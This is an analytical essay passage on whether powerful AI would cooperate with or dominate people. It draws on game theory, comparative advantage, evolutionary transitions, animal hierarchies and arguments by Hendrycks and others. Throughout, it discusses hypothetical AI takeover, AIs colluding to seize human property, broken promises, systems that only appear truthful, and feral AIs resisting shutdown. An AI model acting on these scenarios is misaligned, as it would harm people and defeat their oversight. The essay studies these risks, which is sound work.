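The model starts with two sides that don't depend on each other. A real AI would probably first appear in an economy where it ran on power stations that people maintained and people relied on it, perhaps to manage supply chains. A successful attacker would then destroy something it needed. Suppose this lowers the prize for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500. Peace, which is worth 3,000, is then the better response to a peaceful opponent, even without contracts.

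Suppose the AI then acquires robots that can maintain the power stations. Its prize goes back up to 5,000, while people's prize stays at 2,500 because they still rely on the AI. Attacking is once again the AI's dominant strategy. People would prefer peace if the AI stayed peaceful, but they can work out that it will attack, so they attack too, even though only the AI has become independent.

The incentives also depend on who decides whether to shut the AI down. Humanity as a whole might gain from shutting down a dangerous AI, but the company that runs it could lose its income and fall behind its rivals. The company therefore has less reason to attack first and more reason to leave the AI running for too long.

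Salib and Goldstein set aside AI that could reliably overpower humanity. They grant that such a system might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. But they add that an AI could be far more capable than people and still find them worth trading with.

### Comparative advantage

Their reason is comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Even a worker who is worse at every task can still have one. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend a day designing machines or repairing them.

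| | Designs per day | Repairs per day |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 10 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only 1. Suppose the AI gives the person 5 designs in exchange for a repair. The AI makes 10 designs in the time the repair would have taken and gives away 5, so it comes out 5 ahead. The person ends the day with 5 designs instead of 1. Both gain, even though the AI could have done the repair in a tenth of the time.

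This calculation leaves out the land and energy needed to feed and house the person, which the AI could use to run more hardware. Suppose the AI could produce 3 designs with one person's daily share. If it took that share, it would gain 3 designs but lose the 5 it makes from trade, so it does better to trade. But if better hardware raised the 3 to 20 and nothing else changed, it would do better to take the share.

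| AI's gain per day, in designs | If the person's share yields 3 | If the person's share yields 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trade with the person** | 5 | 5 |
| **Take the land and energy** | 3 | 20 |

Trade no longer protects the person, because the land and energy they use can now power hardware that makes two repairs a day, compared with the person's one. Accepting a lower wage would not help, because even unpaid work would bring the AI only 10 designs a day.

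The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs. The principle assumes that both parties exist and keep what they own, and shows that they can gain by trading. It does not show that the weaker party's work is worth more than its upkeep. When tractors arrived, farm horses could still pull a plough, but their work was often no longer worth the pasture and oats they needed.

This could happen without the AI stealing anything. If AIs bid against one another for land and energy, a person's daily share could come to cost 20 designs, while nobody would pay more than 10 for a day of repairs. People who owned land could live on the rent, but those who lived by their work could not afford to eat.

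The landowner is safe only as long as the AI respects property rights, and the AI would save the rent by seizing the land. If people could ensure that seizing the land would lose the AI more than 15 designs a day, it would still prefer to trade, so the ability to impose losses matters here as it did for Ben.

Salib and Goldstein may be right that people will have something to sell for longer than many expect. If AI labour is scarce while land and energy are plentiful, the first column of the table could describe the world for a long time. But the longer AI development continues, the less safe it is to assume that the yield stays low.

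### Whether a stronger AI would keep its promises

People might try to bargain while they still have the upper hand, for example by letting a young AI grow more powerful if it promises to set aside part of the universe's resources for them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page on their book's website, that people should not make such a deal because the AI would not honour it.

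Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them because they evolved a general dislike of cheating. A good reputation usually helps in the long run, and this dislike was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep promises only when reputation was at stake. AI developers use a very different process, so Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would produce the same dislike. They also see no practical reason for the AI to keep its word once nobody could punish it.

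Yudkowsky and Soares point to the treaties between European colonists and Native Americans, some of which the Europeans broke when they wanted the land and the tribes could no longer resist. In repeated-game terms, the Europeans had reached the last round. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that Europeans mostly kept some of their other agreements, and that some rulers have generously rewarded even foreign supporters. On this evidence, betrayal is a serious risk when power shifts, but not a certainty.

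An AI might be able to bind itself to keep a promise, but according to Yudkowsky and Soares, people could not tell whether it had done so. They compare this to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, when the seller wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell the difference should pay only if the car is at least 80% likely to work. But if sellers can spot an ignorant buyer, they will bring out the broken cars. An AI could offer people tools for checking its honesty, but they couldn't know whether the tools worked. The AI might also be sincere but wrong about what it would want once it became far more capable.

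Two advanced AIs might not have this problem. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, described FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot reads the other player's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. Like the embedded agents described earlier, FairBots can cooperate without the threat of future punishment, but they don't have to be copies of each other.

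Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to rely on formal proofs, and treat FairBot as a simple model of agents that can inspect each other's reasoning. People can't inspect an AI's reasoning in this way, let alone the reasoning of the system it might become. Two superintelligent AIs could therefore have good reason to keep promises to each other but no good reason to keep promises to people.

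### Enforcement by other AIs

One answer to Yudkowsky and Soares is that others can help the weaker party enforce a promise. A bank doesn't empty a pensioner's account, even though she could not win a fight with it, because courts and regulators would step in and other customers would leave. If many AIs of similar strength traded under shared laws, the others might act against an AI that robbed people. Salib and Goldstein argue that law gives millions of separate actors the same expectations about how to behave, which makes it easier for them to act together against a lawbreaker.

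Suppose there are ten equally strong AIs, and each earns 1 unit a year from trading with each of the other nine. One of them could seize people's property and gain 5 units a year from it. If the other nine then refused to trade with it, it would lose 9 units a year, so it would leave the property alone.

But the nine have a reason to respond only if they suspect, for example, that an AI willing to rob people would rob them next. They have much less reason if all ten can agree to divide people's property and keep honouring contracts among themselves. Each would then gain something without losing any trade, and if the AIs could inspect one another's reasoning as FairBot does, they could trust the agreement. Having many AIs therefore protects people only when the AIs cannot drop the rules that protect people without endangering their own property. Using the same courts and ownership records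 for everyone might make people's protections harder to separate from the AIs' own, though AIs that understood the system well enough might still find a way.

### When others adapt

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give another reason to think ruthless behaviour can backfire. They start with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three competing AI systems make fake restaurant bookings to hold tables for their own users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices to match the apparent demand. Every system does what its designers asked, but fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

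Trivedi and colleagues blame what they call solipsistic AI development. Developers train a system on data that doesn't react to it and evaluate it with tests that don't either. They assume that the world will stay the same when people start using the system, and they treat other agents as patterns to predict. But people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour because of the system, and the patterns it learned to exploit may disappear.

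The paper calls a system self-undermining if changes that improve its score on past data lower its score in actual use. The net effect of such a change is the direct gain if nobody else changes their behaviour, minus the loss caused by other agents' reactions. Suppose each extra fake booking would raise a booking system's score by 4 if restaurants carried on as before, but their reaction lowers it by 6. The change then improves the score by 4 on past data but lowers it by 2 in actual use.

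Trivedi and colleagues sketch a proof that systems are self-undermining under certain conditions. Other agents must respond in the way that is best for them, and their responses must hurt the system enough to outweigh its direct gain. Some of the conditions are technical, such as that the responses change smoothly with the system's behaviour.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable system could avoid the problem by predicting how everyone would react. A powerful new AI creates situations for which there are no past data, people change their behaviour when they know that a system is predicting it, and there are too many agents to model all of them in detail. Prediction is already difficult in financial markets, where traders who find a profitable pattern tend to make it disappear by exploiting it. Even perfect prediction would not be enough in an open society, where people expect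 to be able to challenge decisions that affect them.

They also don't trust competition to produce cooperation by itself. They accept that it can when the same identifiable partners meet repeatedly, agents have reputations and can punish one another, and these pressures work before too much damage is done. But AI systems often deal with others anonymously or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies that hide who is responsible.

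The argument is persuasive for an AI among many agents that can adapt to it, because a system that takes everything it can will often provoke reactions that leave it worse off. That doesn't show that the system would do best by accepting a loss to help others. A booking system that learned how restaurants react might just make fewer fake bookings, stopping when another would do it as much harm as good. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" in a different sense, for the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. Individuals can compete within that process, so they don't conclude that a successful AI must be generous.

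The argument also depends on other agents' power to respond. Suppose the restaurants can't detect fake bookings or have no other way to find customers, so their reaction leaves the system 1 worse off instead of 6. Each extra fake booking then leaves it 3 better off. Trivedi and colleagues expect more capable systems to provoke stronger reactions, which is plausible as long as other agents can react. They limit their argument to settings in which the world can "push back". If nobody could effectively resist an AI, the conditions for their proof would not hold, and nobody could enforce the demand that people be able to challenge its decisions.

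An AI that took full account of how other agents would react might also find that it could avoid the resulting losses by taking away their power to react. That could be easier than changing its own behaviour to suit them.

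## What biology and human history show about mergers and hierarchies

In the calculations so far, people and a powerful AI are separate players, each able in principle to manage without the other. Agüera y Arcas expects them to merge instead, because simpler organisms have combined into more complex ones several times in the history of life.

### The major evolutionary transitions

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry called the largest of these changes major evolutionary transitions. In 1995 they listed eight, from the first replicating molecules, through complex cells and many-celled plants and animals, to insect colonies and human societies with language. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter in the online edition of Agüera y Arcas's book, describes the three features they identified. Units that used to reproduce on their own come to reproduce only as parts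 of a larger whole. They divide labour among themselves. New ways of storing and passing on information also appear, which give natural selection something new to act on.

Symbiogenesis is the creation of a new kind of organism through the merger of existing ones. The standard example is the origin of mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food inside animal and plant cells. Their ancestors were free-living bacteria until another single-celled organism took them in roughly two billion years ago. The biologist Lynn Margulis championed this account in the 1960s.

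*Origins*, the first chapter of Agüera y Arcas's Antikythera book, gives symbiogenesis a much larger role than classical evolutionary theory does. When a species branches, as Darwin's finches did into species with different beaks, the new branches are usually no more complex than their ancestor. When one cell comes to live inside another, the result has more parts than either cell had, and more ways to vary. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks that mergers, more than random mutation, explain why life has become more complex.

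He adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution to the list. In the Industrial Revolution, he says, people joined with coal-burning machines, and the world's population grew from about one billion in 1800 to eight billion today. Talking to Bratton, he accepted that AI would be something like a ninth stage. He argues that AI systems depend on people, crops and human culture even more than people do, and that they have no reason to steal anyone's food or romantic partner.

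Whether AI belongs on the list depends on the definition. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines a transition as a process after which units that could replicate independently no longer can. AI has not caused this, since people still have children without its help. When Bratton asked for a criterion, Agüera y Arcas offered a looser one, "how big a deal it is on a planetary scale". An ice age would also meet that criterion. A transition in the strict sense would leave people unable to reproduce without AI, which would be reassuring only if the AI treated them well.

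### Programs that copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas also has evidence from an experiment he ran with Alakuijala and colleagues (*Computational Life*, 2024). They started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a very simple language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions and the computer skips most of the rest. They then repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them end to end, ran the result as a single program and separated the halves. Some instructions copy a byte from one place to another, so a run can rewrite either half. The set-up didn't reward any particular behaviour, yet stable self-copying programs emerged within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 trials.

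In his book, Agüera y Arcas interprets this as symbiogenesis. Fragments of code that copied themselves badly combined into longer ones that copied themselves better, until one could copy a whole string. Smaller copiers then appeared inside the successful strings. Some destroyed their host's ability to copy itself and so lost their own home, while others protected the host by keeping spare copies of its code. He concludes that the overall tendency is towards symbiosis.

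His team has since weakened part of this interpretation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that detects a self-copying program when it first appears, without waiting for it to take over. This let them compare interacting programs with isolated ones.

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before one copies itself |
|---|---|
| Interaction between programs | 5 million |
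| At random, with every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| At random, with about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| As above, plus one more useful byte value among the instructions | 94,000 |
| Gradual mutation (1 byte in 200 per step) with the same mix of bytes | 1.9 million |

Chance beats interaction here only when the mixture of bytes is rich in useful ones. If every byte value is equally likely, gradual mutation takes at least 200 million programs. The experiment shows that interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-copying programs, but it doesn't prove that interaction is useless, because the researchers chose the rich mixtures.

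Knierim and colleagues also blocked mergers directly. They counted a merger whenever a program copied a stretch of bytes that no earlier step had copied together, and they cancelled any interaction that stacked too many mergers. Self-copying programs still appeared but no longer took over. Under the tightest limits that still allowed copying, they appeared slightly later. The team still believes that living things make powerful use of recombination, but no longer considers these interactions an effective model of it.

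The takeover is also an odd example of cooperation. When a self-copying program runs next to another string, it overwrites that string with a copy of itself. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call the overwritten string "food".

### The prediction of a plural, social intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that if AI follows the path of earlier transitions, the next leap will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears" (humans). They consider it almost certainly wrong to picture advanced AI as a single system that improves itself until it outthinks everyone, as many people do.

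One view is that each earlier leap in intelligence was a new way of connecting minds. Among primates, intelligence grew with the size of the social group. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served.

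Evans and colleagues find something similar inside current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often read like a discussion in which several speakers question and correct one another. This conversational style becomes more common when developers reward a model only for accurate reasoning. Evans and colleagues say the style accounts for the models' advantage on hard problems.

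This is some evidence that varied perspectives improve reasoning, but it is little evidence about cooperation. The speakers inside a model have no separate interests, so none of them gives anything up for another. A single all-powerful AI could hold the same debate with itself before acting against everybody else's wishes. A large number of agents would not be enough to show cooperation either. Evans and colleagues expect agents to copy themselves, divide subtasks among the copies and recombine the results. If a million copies shared one goal, outsiders would in effect face a single agent.

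Evans and colleagues would keep the peace through institutions with fixed roles, like the judge and jury in a courtroom, rather than rely on sociability. They also want AI systems to audit one another. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for unequal effects on different groups. "Power must check power", they write. This is sensible advice for making a plural future go well, but it would be less necessary if plural intelligence were cooperative by nature.

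### What happens to the parts

Mitochondria have succeeded in the sense that they have lasted a long time, but they can't live outside a cell. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* describes how the bacteria that became mitochondria lost their independence. Most of their genes disappeared or moved to the host, they came to import proteins from it, and its nucleus took control of when they divide. People could likewise persist as parts of a larger system and have no say in how it runs.

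The merger may not have begun with mutual benefit, either. *Organellar Evolution* presents mitochondria as descendants of a parasite that invaded a larger cell, which gradually adapted to it. It presents plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plants, as descendants of prey that a cell swallowed but failed to digest. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* treats a parasitic origin for mitochondria as reasonable, though unproven. It also mentions cells that researchers deliberately infected with bacteria. After several years the cells depended on the bacteria, but that doesn't mean they were better off than before the infection.

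Agüera y Arcas says evolution tends towards symbiosis, by which he means only the mutually beneficial kind. He therefore claims that parasites tend to become partners, because a parasite that kills its host has nowhere left to live. He notes that at least 8% of human DNA consists of the remains of viruses, and that some of this viral DNA now helps to form the placenta.

In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) model hosts and the small organisms that live inside their cells, each dependent on the other. Selection pushes each to extract resources from the other, and the balance usually tips towards exploitation of the host. This is especially likely when each host cell contains many of the smaller organisms, when they mutate or multiply faster, or when they can spread between hosts. The host evolves to exploit them in return, and the result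 is often a stalemate. Lynch and colleagues add that there is little direct evidence of mutual benefit in many partnerships that look mutual.

Their condition about spreading is worrying in the case of AI. A bacterium that passes only from mother to offspring dies out if its hosts do, whereas one that can move to a new host can survive after wearing out the old one. AI software can move quickly between companies or data centres, so its survival would depend on having some host, but not on the welfare of any particular group of people.

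### Enforcement inside groups and competition between them

Even a successful merger leaves some conflicts of interest. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* divides a transition into three stages, in which a group forms, is maintained and turns into something more complex, and notes that conflict can arise at each stage. In many ants, bees and wasps, for instance, workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, so the queen and workers have conflicting interests in whose sons the colony raises.

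Kin selection explains how some colonies resolve conflict over whose sons are raised. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, who are her brothers, is 0.25. If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's relatedness to another worker's sons is 0.375, so selection does not favor workers that prevent each other from having sons. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, most workers are half-sisters and the average falls to 0.15. Selection then favors raising the queen's sons instead. Honeybee queens mate with many males, and honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so cooperation in the hive depends partly on policing.

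Cooperation inside a group can also make the group more dangerous to others. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, whenever a successful group splits, another group is eliminated. Honeypot ants similarly raid weaker colonies, kill or drive off the queen, and carry the young home to work for them. Armies are among the most cooperative organisations people have built. Contests between cooperating groups have grown larger as the groups themselves have grown.

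Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that some mergers harm their members. He cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argues that farming greatly damaged people's health and freedom over the past ten thousand years. He also doubts that battery chickens are big winners just because there are so many of them. When British textile workers resisted new machinery in the 1810s, the factory owners defeated them and laid off as many workers as they could. He still believes that technology has created far more livelihoods than it has destroyed, which is probably true over two centuries. But if the AI transition followed the same course, many people would not live to see the benefits.

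The list of transitions has another weakness as evidence, because it contains only successes. It leaves out partnerships that failed, such as those in which one party ate the other, so it can't show how often partnerships succeed. Eight transitions would be a success rate of 80% if ten partnerships in the history of life had a real chance of becoming a new kind of organism, but less than 0.1% if 10,000 did.

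We have better records of failure from computer experiments. In *Computational Life*, 60% of the trials had produced no stable self-copying program after 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language in which self-copying programs are possible, but none appeared. In an older system called Coreworld, researchers inserted a working self-copying program, but mutations eventually drove it extinct.

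### Why animals form hierarchies

Maynard Smith also helped devise the hawk-dove game, the standard model of why animals rank themselves. Two animals compete for a prize worth 2 points. An animal that plays hawk fights until it wins or loses 4 points through injury. An animal that plays dove makes a show of strength but retreats if attacked. Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so they average −1. Two doves each get the prize half the time, so they average 1. The table gives the row player's average score.

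| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Neither strategy can take over, because a lone hawk among doves gets 2 per contest while the doves get 1 from each other, and a lone dove among hawks gets 0 while the hawks get −1 from each other. If the others play hawk in a share p of contests, playing hawk brings −p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 3p, on average, and playing dove brings 1 − p. The two are equal when p is 1/2, so in a stable population animals play hawk in half of their contests.

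Each animal then averages 1/2, whereas animals in a population of doves would average 1. The difference is due to fighting. Both animals play hawk in a quarter of contests, and one of them loses 4 each time, so the average loss from fighting is 1 per contest, or 1/2 per animal.

A ranking avoids this loss if the animals recognise one another and, in every pair, the higher-ranking one plays hawk and the other plays dove. The lower-ranking animal gets 0 but would average −1 if it fought back. The higher-ranking animal gets 2 and would get only 1 if it played dove. This is a Nash equilibrium in which neither risks injury, and the average score goes back up to 1.

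The gains are unequal. An animal that outranks half of its group averages 1, one at the top gets 2 every time, and one at the bottom gets nothing. Everyone averaged 1/2 before the ranking, so it benefits any animal that outranks more than a quarter of the others. The rest would be better off without it, but none of them can improve its position by fighting on its own.

Agüera y Arcas agrees that ranking is a way to avoid constant squabbling, but he calls it a trick for animals of the same species and so rejects rankings between species. However, the hawk-dove game can apply between species too, because it requires only that both sides want the same prize and would be hurt by fighting over it. Large birds regularly chase smaller species away from garden feeders, and lions and hyenas compete for the same carcasses. AI systems and people could want the same land or electricity. Agüera y Arcas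 concedes that, unlike wheat or a cat, AI can model the whole of human behaviour, including jealousy and the urge to control.

The game also shows when restraint disappears. If an injury means a loss of 1 instead of 4, two hawks average 1/2 each, which is more than a dove gets against a hawk. Hawk is then the dominant strategy. If only one side can be injured, that side does best by yielding, and the other can take the prize every time without a fight.

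### How foragers kept leaders in check

Weak individuals can overpower a strong one if they act together. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) that many human foragers kept their small nomadic bands equal in this way. In his account, band members still had the urge to dominate, but the rank and file joined forces against anyone who tried to give orders. They criticised and mocked him, ignored his commands, moved away from him or drove him out, and in extreme cases killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy because the many dominate the would-be ruler.

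Suppose a bully takes meat worth 2 points from each of ten people, and the effort and danger of stopping him amount to a loss of 10 points. Nobody gains by confronting him alone. If all ten share the burden, each loses 1 point to save 2. Each would still prefer to leave the job to the other nine, so a band has good reason to begin with mockery, which takes very little effort and carries very little danger.

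Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, connect this kind of equality with the major transitions. They propose that the challenges of moving to a more land-based way of life favoured cooperation among early human ancestors. Cooperation and traits such as communication and technology then reinforced one another, eventually leading to egalitarian forager societies whose members suppressed competition among themselves, as honeybee workers do.

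People in an equal society do not always help each other. Agüera y Arcas uses the Pirahã of the Amazon as an example of a people who share resources readily and have no social hierarchy. He also retells an episode reported by Daniel Everett, who lived among them. The Pirahã expected each person to manage alone, and when a woman in a difficult labour cried out for a whole day within earshot of others, nobody came, and she and her baby died.

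Modern foragers are also an imperfect guide to prehistory, and not all foragers were egalitarian. On the northwest coast of North America, peoples who lived largely on salmon had nobles, commoners and slaves, although they grew no crops. Their large food stores and valuable fishing sites were worth controlling and hard for a dissatisfied follower to leave behind.

### How voluntary leadership can become despotism

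If foragers were good at resisting bullies, it is puzzling that despots ever appeared, because a despot needs followers to coerce people and an egalitarian group will not supply them. Simon Powers and Laurent Lehmann (2014) offer a solution in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership and despotism*. In their model, people live in separate groups and differ in whether they prefer to have a leader, how much they keep for themselves as leaders and how readily they move away as followers. Preferences that lead to more surviving offspring become more common.

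Leadership begins without coercion, when people benefit from a leader who helps them coordinate on something productive, such as building an irrigation system. The extra food then lets the group grow. Leaderless groups can no longer make a living in the same area, so followers cannot go back to their old way of life. If moving elsewhere is also difficult, the leader can keep more and more of the surplus.

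Suppose, for example, that a family without a leader produces 10 sacks of grain a year, and a family on a leader's canal produces 16. The leader can take up to 6 before the family would rather leave. Some generations later, larger groups have filled the valley, and a family on its own could produce only 4. A more generous leader in the next valley would let the family keep 12, but it would lose 7 by moving, leaving 5. The family's current leader can therefore take 11 of the 16 sacks without driving it away, which leaves it with half of what its ancestors had before there were any leaders.

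The model shows that this sequence is possible, and Powers and Lehmann think early farming societies probably met its conditions. But some early states grew through conquest, so the model can't explain how all of them arose.

Technology can also remove the option to leave. Agüera y Arcas imagines an electromagnetic pulse that destroys most of the electronics in the United States. In 1924, when only half of American households had electricity, this would not have been a catastrophe. Today it would cause mass death, because water, food and transport all rely on electronics. He concludes that "dependency is vulnerability". People might adopt AI just as gradually, benefiting at each step, until they could no longer refuse its terms or those of the company that controls it.

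Coercion can also turn into voluntary cooperation. *Eusociality through conflict dissolution* models a mother insect that manipulates some of her offspring into helping her instead of breeding. With their help, she can specialise in laying eggs and raise many more young. Eventually each helper adds so many relatives that helping spreads its genes better than breeding would. The conflict then ends and the manipulation is no longer necessary, but the helpers have become a caste of workers.

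### Hierarchy in research teams

Hierarchy has costs and benefits even when everyone joins freely. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used almost 90,000 self-reports of who did what on published papers to separate leading roles, such as designing the research, from supporting roles, such as collecting data. They measured how flat a team was by the share of its members in leading roles, then estimated that share for more than 16 million other papers. (Evans also co-authored the paper on plural intelligence.)

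Xu, Wu and Evans found that hierarchical scientific teams produced less novel work than flat ones and more often developed existing ideas. The hierarchical teams' papers gained more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term. Hierarchy was also associated with higher productivity for the people at the top and lower productivity for those beneath them. The pattern held when the researchers compared the same scientist on flat and hierarchical teams of the same size, so it doesn't simply reflect which scientists choose which kind of team. The type of project could still explain part of it, because a large, well-understood task may call for one leader and many assistants.

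Flat teams therefore look better for finding new ideas, and hierarchical ones may suit work whose direction is already clear. In their paper on AI, Evans and colleagues list hierarchy, specialisation and structured disagreement among the features of effective groups.

### Applying the record to AI

Cooperation and hierarchy both recur in nature and human history, often in the same group, and the conditions that favour each are fairly well understood. Close partnerships are more likely to stay peaceful when the partners can reproduce only together. Dominance rankings spare everyone injury when fights would harm both sides. Rulers show restraint when their subjects can leave or band together against them.

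We can't conclude from these cases that either pattern would hold for other kinds of minds. Every case so far involves organisms that evolved on Earth, and nobody has established whether selection acts on AI in a comparable way. People and animals also have limits that an AI might not share. They have only one body, which needs food and sleep, and they take years to raise a successor, while an AI could run in many places at once and copy itself in minutes.

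This difference matters most for Boehm's foragers, whose method worked because even the strongest hunter was only somewhat stronger than his neighbours and had to sleep among them. A powerful AI might never be as vulnerable as a sleeping hunter, and mockery might not bother it. People could still band together to cut off its electricity if they controlled the power stations and the AI didn't have enough human allies to stop them.

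## Whether AI systems would come to seek control

Animals compete for rank because those that won food and mates left more offspring, and people inherited some of the same urges. AI systems have no such ancestry, and LeCun and Zador conclude in Scientific American that an AI would have no wish to rule anyone. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, so the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, whereas an AI gets its goal from its designers.

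LeCun and Zador's examples include Asian elephants. Females live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but female orangutans don't seek dominance. If the sexes are about equally intelligent, intelligence can't explain the difference. LeCun and Zador think testosterone explains more of it.

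The examples show that a clever agent need not want to dominate. But an AI might still come to seek control if competition among developers acted like natural selection and favoured systems that took it, or if control helped it achieve whatever goal its designers had given it.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which involves genes: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

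Hendrycks expects AI to meet all three. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many kinds of agent. Developers adapt earlier systems to make new ones, and even when they train a system from scratch they reuse old data and designs. Companies also copy products that sell and drop those that don't. Web browsers already evolve in this way. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now promotes a browser built on the same technology.

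The more doubtful premise is that selfish systems will spread faster. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. It requires no conscious intention, just as a cuckoo needs no ill will to lay its egg in another bird's nest. If one company tells its AI not to break the law and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law, the rival's AI has every option the first one has and can also commit some profitable crimes. Similarly, if two AIs do the same job but one has become so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance, that one is more likely to survive.

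Even a small advantage compounds over generations. Suppose 1% of agents have the looser instruction, and companies copy them 10% more often than the rest in each generation. Agents with the looser instruction become the majority after 49 generations. That many human generations would take more than a thousand years, but if companies replaced their agents every month, it would take about four years. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually pass in minutes.

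He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games and was stronger and more versatile, but harder to understand. Large language models then gained abilities their developers had not expected. These examples are good evidence that developers will give up some understanding for better performance, but weaker evidence for selfishness, since none of these systems spread by resisting its makers.

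### Why cooperation might leave people out

Natural selection can also favour cooperation, as Nowak's five rules show, but Hendrycks expects the mechanisms that usually produce it to make AIs kind to one another and not to people. As with the honeybees, reciprocity would protect people only while they had something to offer.

Kin selection would work against people, who are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (Kin selection favours helping a relative when the ratio of cost to benefit is below their relatedness. Hendrycks says the ratio must be above it, but correcting this doesn't change his conclusion.) Selection between groups would also favour groups made up only of AIs once people added nothing to a mixed group. Those groups might treat outsiders as honeypot ants treat weaker colonies.

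A more intelligent AI might instead reason its way to being good. According to Hendrycks, people could rely on this only if three things were true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the AI would act on them. If each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only 51%. A powerful AI that sought the greatest total pleasure, for example, might replace people with machines that feel more pleasure using the same space and energy.

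### An alliance against selfish AIs

Hendrycks proposes several remedies, including better training objectives and a separate module (an "artificial conscience") that blocks an agent's immoral actions. His remedy for conflict among many AIs is an "AI Leviathan", named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for a collective that holds a monopoly on legitimate force. Cooperating AIs, with help from people, would band together against any AI that tried to seize power, as Boehm's foragers did against bullies.

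The alliance works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. An AI with 40% of the total power would face an alliance with 60%, but an AI with 60% could defeat the rest. Hendrycks acknowledges that power often becomes highly concentrated, and he lists collusion as one of the risks.

The alliance also has the same weakness as the ten trading AIs described earlier, in that its members would have little reason to stop an AI that threatened only people. Hendrycks wants the alliance to represent people too. But once people have little to offer, this would protect them only if the alliance's members already cared about them, and Hendrycks thinks competition makes such AIs hard to sustain.

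### Breeding instead of wild selection

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that whether selfishness evolves depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce. Wolves and poodles both come from populations that meet the conditions, but human breeders chose which poodles reproduced.

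Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the standard biological case, individuals inherit from a few parents and change by small, unplanned steps. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rivals, redesign systems in large leaps and partly understand what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders can choose docile and obedient animals.

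The arithmetic of selection is the same in both cases. If companies copy law-abiding AIs 10% more often because customers and regulators shun lawbreaking ones, the lawbreakers fall from half the population to about 1% in 48 generations. Hendrycks has to show that buyers will reward harmful conduct or fail to notice it, while Boudry and Friederich have to show that buyers can tell a docile system from one that only seems docile.

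Hendrycks reasonably argues that developers reward AI systems for answers that people believe to be true, so a system can do well by telling people what they expect to hear. Selecting systems this way may produce ones that only appear truthful. Such a system is still far from one that wants power, but its developers have less control over it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which superintelligent AIs go feral, meaning that they reproduce and compete without human supervision. Selection could then favour the AIs best at staying alive and eliminating rivals. Such AIs would resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off.

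### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry (co-author of the list of major evolutionary transitions) and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in PNAS that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. In their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose what counts as fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes.

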